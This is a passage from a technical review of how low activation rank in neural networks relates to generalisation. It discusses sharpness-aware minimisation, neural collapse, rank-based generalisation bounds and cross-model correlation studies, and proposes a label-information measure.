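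Reinforcement-learning agents meet unfamiliar situations when they play, so their scores partly measure generalisation. But Gulcehre and colleagues found no sign of overfitting in the late collapse. The networks seemed instead to lose the ability to fit the data. This evidence is therefore closer to the experiments in which collapsed networks could not learn than to a comparison of how well equally trained networks generalise.

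### Smaller margins in deep classifiers

Garrod and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. They trained their ResNet-20 networks with added ReLU layers on MNIST for 4,000 epochs without weight decay. The networks classified nearly all the training images correctly early on, so their test accuracy did not depend on whether they could fit the data. They measured rank as the entropy-based effective rank of the matrix of average scores per class, which is ten by ten however many images are averaged.

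Across 45 networks, those with lower effective rank generally had lower test accuracy. Garrod and colleagues suggest that low-rank networks separate the classes by smaller margins, where the margin is the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Dividing the margin by the overall size of the score matrix measures this separation independently of the scale of the scores.

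The next table uses their formulas to compare neural collapse with a rank-2 arrangement for ten classes in a linear network with four weight matrices. In the rank-2 arrangement, which they prove is best for very deep networks under some assumptions, the class averages are evenly spaced around a circle.

| | Neural collapse, rank 9 | Circle, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin relative to the size of the score matrix | 0.333 | 0.027 |
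| Size of the score matrix for weights of a fixed size | 0.012 | 0.25 |
| Resulting margin | 0.0041 | 0.0068 |

Relative to its size, the circle separates the classes by a margin twelve times smaller. But its scores are about 20 times larger, as described earlier, so the actual margin is larger and the training loss can be lower. The network is more confident on its training images, but neighbouring classes on the circle are only 36 degrees apart.

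Garrod and colleagues note two exceptions to the link between higher rank and better accuracy. Networks with random weights can have a high rank and poor accuracy, and networks with neural collapse have a low rank and the best accuracy. Whether the second is an exception depends on which matrix is measured. A rank of 9 is low for a hidden layer of 50 or more units, but it is the maximum for a ten-class score matrix with its mean removed. On their measure, neural collapse has a high rank.

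The evidence is still limited. The accuracy comparison covers only MNIST, and Garrod and colleagues varied the rank by changing the depth and width of the added layers, which could affect accuracy independently of rank. All the networks trained with batches of 10,000, so the results don't show the effect of batch size.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for flat minima. At each step, it moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the batch's loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. It often improves test accuracy. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues found in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) that SAM also lowers the rank of activations.

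They measured rank as the number of principal components needed to cover 99% of the variance in a layer's activations. This measure uses squared singular values, so it generally gives a lower rank than the count in the reinforcement-learning studies. For the list of singular values that halves at each step, it gives 4 instead of 7, ignoring the mean subtraction in principal component analysis.

"Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features" reports experiments with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. It gives the rank of the features at the third of the network's four stages, because neural collapse already lowers the rank at the last one. On all three datasets, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) lowered both the test error and the rank. As SAM's perturbation radius $\rho$ increased, the rank kept falling, but the test error fell and then rose, so the lowest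 test error did not come with the lowest rank.

The effect also appeared in published ImageNet models, measured on 12,800 images. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, SAM lowered the rank of the last block from 680 to 617 and that of the middle block from 412 to 346. The one exception was a layer in an MLP-Mixer, whose rank rose from 301 to 477.

### How SAM silences units

The clearest explanation comes from a network with one hidden ReLU layer, whose output is

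$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j), \qquad z_j = w_j \cdot x.$$

To a first approximation, SAM minimises the loss plus $\rho$ times the length of the loss gradient. With a squared-error loss, that length is proportional to the size of the error times the length of the gradient of $f$, and

$$\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 = \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)^2 + \lVert x\rVert^2 \sum_{j\ \text{active}} a_j^2.$$

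The first sum appears because a change in $a_j$ affects the output in proportion to the output of unit $j$. SAM can therefore shorten the gradient by making units respond less. With learning rate $\eta$ and loss $\ell$, each step lowers $z_j$ for every active unit by

$$\eta\rho\,\frac{\sqrt{\ell}}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert}\,\lVert x\rVert^2\, z_j,$$

in addition to the usual change that fits the data. The usual change restores units that the network needs, and the others fade. The effect is strongest early in training, when the loss is high.

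On a single example, this push shrinks $z_j$ towards zero without taking it below zero. But lowering a unit's response to one input also lowers its responses to similar inputs, some of which can become negative. Once a ReLU unit's response is negative for every training input, the unit receives no gradient and stays inactive.

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained such a network, with 100 hidden units, to imitate one with three hidden units. SAM reduced the rank of its activations from 19 to 4, measured at a stricter threshold of 99.99% of the variance. At the largest $\rho$, only 10 of the 100 units responded to any training example. The weights grew larger as $\rho$ increased, so SAM does not work like weight decay.

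This account only partly holds for deeper networks. In one version of ResNet-18, the share of active units in the last stage fell from 100% to 77% at the largest $\rho$. In a vision transformer, the number of active units did not fall, and most of the rank reduction came from the attention layers.

Silent units matter for the 2022 proposal because they add singular values of zero. On a large enough batch of training inputs, the count that Oyedotun and colleagues use would show that SAM causes heavy near-rank loss in the small network, even though SAM usually improves test accuracy. Under SAM, flat minima are also associated with low rank. If the same link held across batch sizes, large-batch networks would have higher-rank activations, because they tend to end in sharper minima.

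### Imposing low rank directly

If low rank were the reason SAM helps, lowering the rank in another way should help too. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this with networks that match photographs to captions from the MS-COCO dataset. They replaced the last weight matrix in both the image and text networks with a product of two matrices joined by a narrow layer, whose width limits the rank.

With a fixed bottleneck, the error fell from 23.3% to 22.7% for one direction of matching and rose from 22.2% to 22.9% for the other. SAM cut the same two errors by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points. The paper concludes that low rank is a useful side effect of SAM but does not explain its gains on natural data. Huh and colleagues had also found that penalising effective rank directly barely changed accuracy. The bottleneck test covers only the last layers and one task, and a fixed bottleneck may be a cruder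 way to reduce rank than SAM, which lowers the rank of many layers by different amounts.

### Guarantees based on rank

Theory gives another reason to expect low rank to help. A generalisation bound is a guarantee that, with high probability, the train-test difference is below some value. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound for fully connected networks that depends on the activations of the trained network. Without constants and logarithmic factors, and with some simplification, it is

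$$\text{test loss} - \text{training loss} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l}(d_l + d_{l-1})\,r_{l-1}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d_l$ is the width of layer $l$, and $r_{l-1}$ is roughly the number of directions that the training set's activations occupy when they enter that layer.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights. If its inputs occupy only ten directions, about 20,000 numbers are enough to describe its effect on the training data, because they specify those directions and where the layer sends them. With 50,000 training examples, the formula gives 6.3 if the inputs use all 1,000 directions and 0.63 if they use ten. For a loss between 0 and 1, only the second figure is informative, because the generalisation gap cannot exceed 1.

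Li and Xu trained fully connected networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST, and varied the width of the last seven from 64 to 4,096 units. The number of occupied directions fell sharply during training after a short initial phase. The last hidden layer used 13 directions at the smallest width and 14 at the largest. The total over all layers was 4,970 in the smallest network and 3,908 in the largest, although the largest has far more weights.

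The count of directions depends on the size of the weights and on a resolution chosen to make the bound as small as possible. In a 110-layer ResNet, most of the listed layers had a count of zero. These layers must still carry information, since the network classifies images, so a zero means only that every direction falls below the chosen resolution. Calculating the bound from the training data alone requires a condition on the activations that nobody has yet verified.

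A bound on the train-test gap does not ensure good test accuracy. A network whose layers have collapsed before training may do equally badly on training and test images, and so have a small gap. Low rank limits how far test loss can exceed training loss, so it helps only if the network still fits the training data.

*On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio, 2024) proves a generalisation bound based on the exact rank of the weight matrices. For any one input, a ReLU network acts like a product of its weight matrices with some rows set to zero. The rank of this product cannot exceed the smallest rank among them, so one low-rank layer limits how much the network's output can vary. Earlier proofs could multiply together a rank factor from every layer, which this argument avoids.

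For a network of $L$ layers with width $h$ and maximum rank $r$, trained on $m$ examples, the bound of Pinto and colleagues grows as

$$L\,r\,\sqrt{h/m}.$$

Two older bounds for the same networks grow as $\sqrt{L^3rh/m}$, so the new one is better only if the rank is below the number of layers. With $L = 20$ layers of $h = 1{,}000$ units and $m = 50{,}000$ examples, the new formula gives 14 at rank 5 and 141 at rank 50, compared with 28 and 89 for the older ones. All four values are far too large to predict a real train-test difference. Each bound also contains the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices, and the new one contains a constant raised to the power $L$, which Pinto and colleagues suspect is an artefact of their proof.

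### Correlations across pretrained models

A third kind of evidence compares many trained models. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the participation ratio of mean-centred activations in 52 image classifiers from 13 families, all trained on ImageNet, using a sample of 2,000 images.

In one study, models with a higher participation ratio in the final layer tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.50, or 0.67 after adjusting for the number of parameters. But models whose ratio fell more between the first and last layers were also more accurate, with a correlation of −0.65. The study can therefore seem to support either high or low rank, depending on whether one looks at the final value or the change.

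In text models, the correlation between final-layer ratio and accuracy reversed sign. It was −0.96 across eight models that Yadav trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. The most accurate of these had a ratio of 1.27 and the least accurate had 4.43. In a three-class task with four models, the correlation was −0.94.

The number of classes may explain the reversal. Separating two classes takes one direction, so a ratio near 1 is enough. Separating a thousand ImageNet classes equally well takes up to 999, so a low ratio may mean useful directions are missing. Two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 do not fit this explanation. One had a ratio of 4.1 and an accuracy of 94.39%, while the other had a ratio of 9.8, close to the nine directions that ten classes need, but an accuracy of only 86.84%.

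These are all correlations across models that differ in architecture and training recipe, and Yadav adjusted only for the number of parameters. In Kulkarni and colleagues' language models, a strong correlation between rank and loss almost disappeared once they controlled for the training settings.

Yadav also argues that the link is causal, because adding random noise to the last hidden layer raised the participation ratio and lowered accuracy. But noise can harm a network whatever it does to the ratio. In one ResNet-18, the strongest noise raised the ratio from 9.8 to about 229 but lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, while the same noise lowered a DenseNet-121's accuracy by 75.7 points. The loss of accuracy seems to depend more on how sensitive the network is to noise than on the number of directions in its activations.

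### Directions the task needs

Yadav's most useful experiment removed directions instead of adding noise, keeping only the strongest principal components of the 512-unit last hidden layer in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Components kept | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 48 | −0.03 |
| 16 | −0.02 |
| 9 | −0.05 |
| 8 | −3.02 |
| 7 | −5.18 |

The network performed almost as well with nine of its 512 directions as with all of them, but going from nine to eight lowered its performance by three points. Nine is also the rank that neural collapse produces with ten classes.

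This distinction between needed and unneeded directions fits most of the evidence. In the small two-layer network, SAM silences units that are not needed to fit the data, so the rank falls and the network does at least as well. In an agent whose ReLU units die after long training, useful units can die too. In the deep MNIST classifiers, the rank fell below nine, where every direction helps to separate the classes.

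Rank alone does not show whether a weak direction matters for classification. In the earlier example, a three-unit layer received the inputs (2, 0.00001) and (2, −0.00001), and its singular values were 4 and 0.00002. The near-rank loss is one regardless of the inputs' classes, but the weak direction is unnecessary if they are two pictures of the same class and is the only thing that distinguishes them if they belong to different classes.

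A study could measure the difference by checking how much of the label information lies in the strong directions. Let $Y$ be a matrix with one row per class and one column per input, containing 1 where the input belongs to the class and 0 elsewhere, with each row's mean subtracted. Let $v_k$ be the list of coefficients for combining the inputs that gives the $k$-th singular value of the activation matrix. The share of the label information missing from the strong directions is

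$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k:\,\sigma_k > 0.0001}\lVert Y v_k\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}.$$

$s$ is also the share of the variation in the labels that the best linear prediction from the strong directions does not explain. In the two-class example, $s$ is 1 because the strong direction is the same for both inputs. Under complete neural collapse, $s$ is 0, no matter how many other directions have vanished.

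The evaluation batch must contain many more inputs than the layer has units, because with few inputs even random directions can fit the labels. For a layer of 512 units and 10,000 test images, random directions would account for at most about 5% of the variation in the labels. As with the counts, every network should receive the same images.

This measure works best near the output, where the classes should be linearly separable. An early layer can have a low linear score and still hold information that later layers have yet to process. To test an early layer, a researcher could remove its weak directions, freeze everything below it, and retrain the layers above it. If test accuracy recovers to its original level, the task did not need the missing directions. Removing them without retraining, as Yadav did, shows only which directions the network already uses, and would miss any that became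 too weak for it to learn from.
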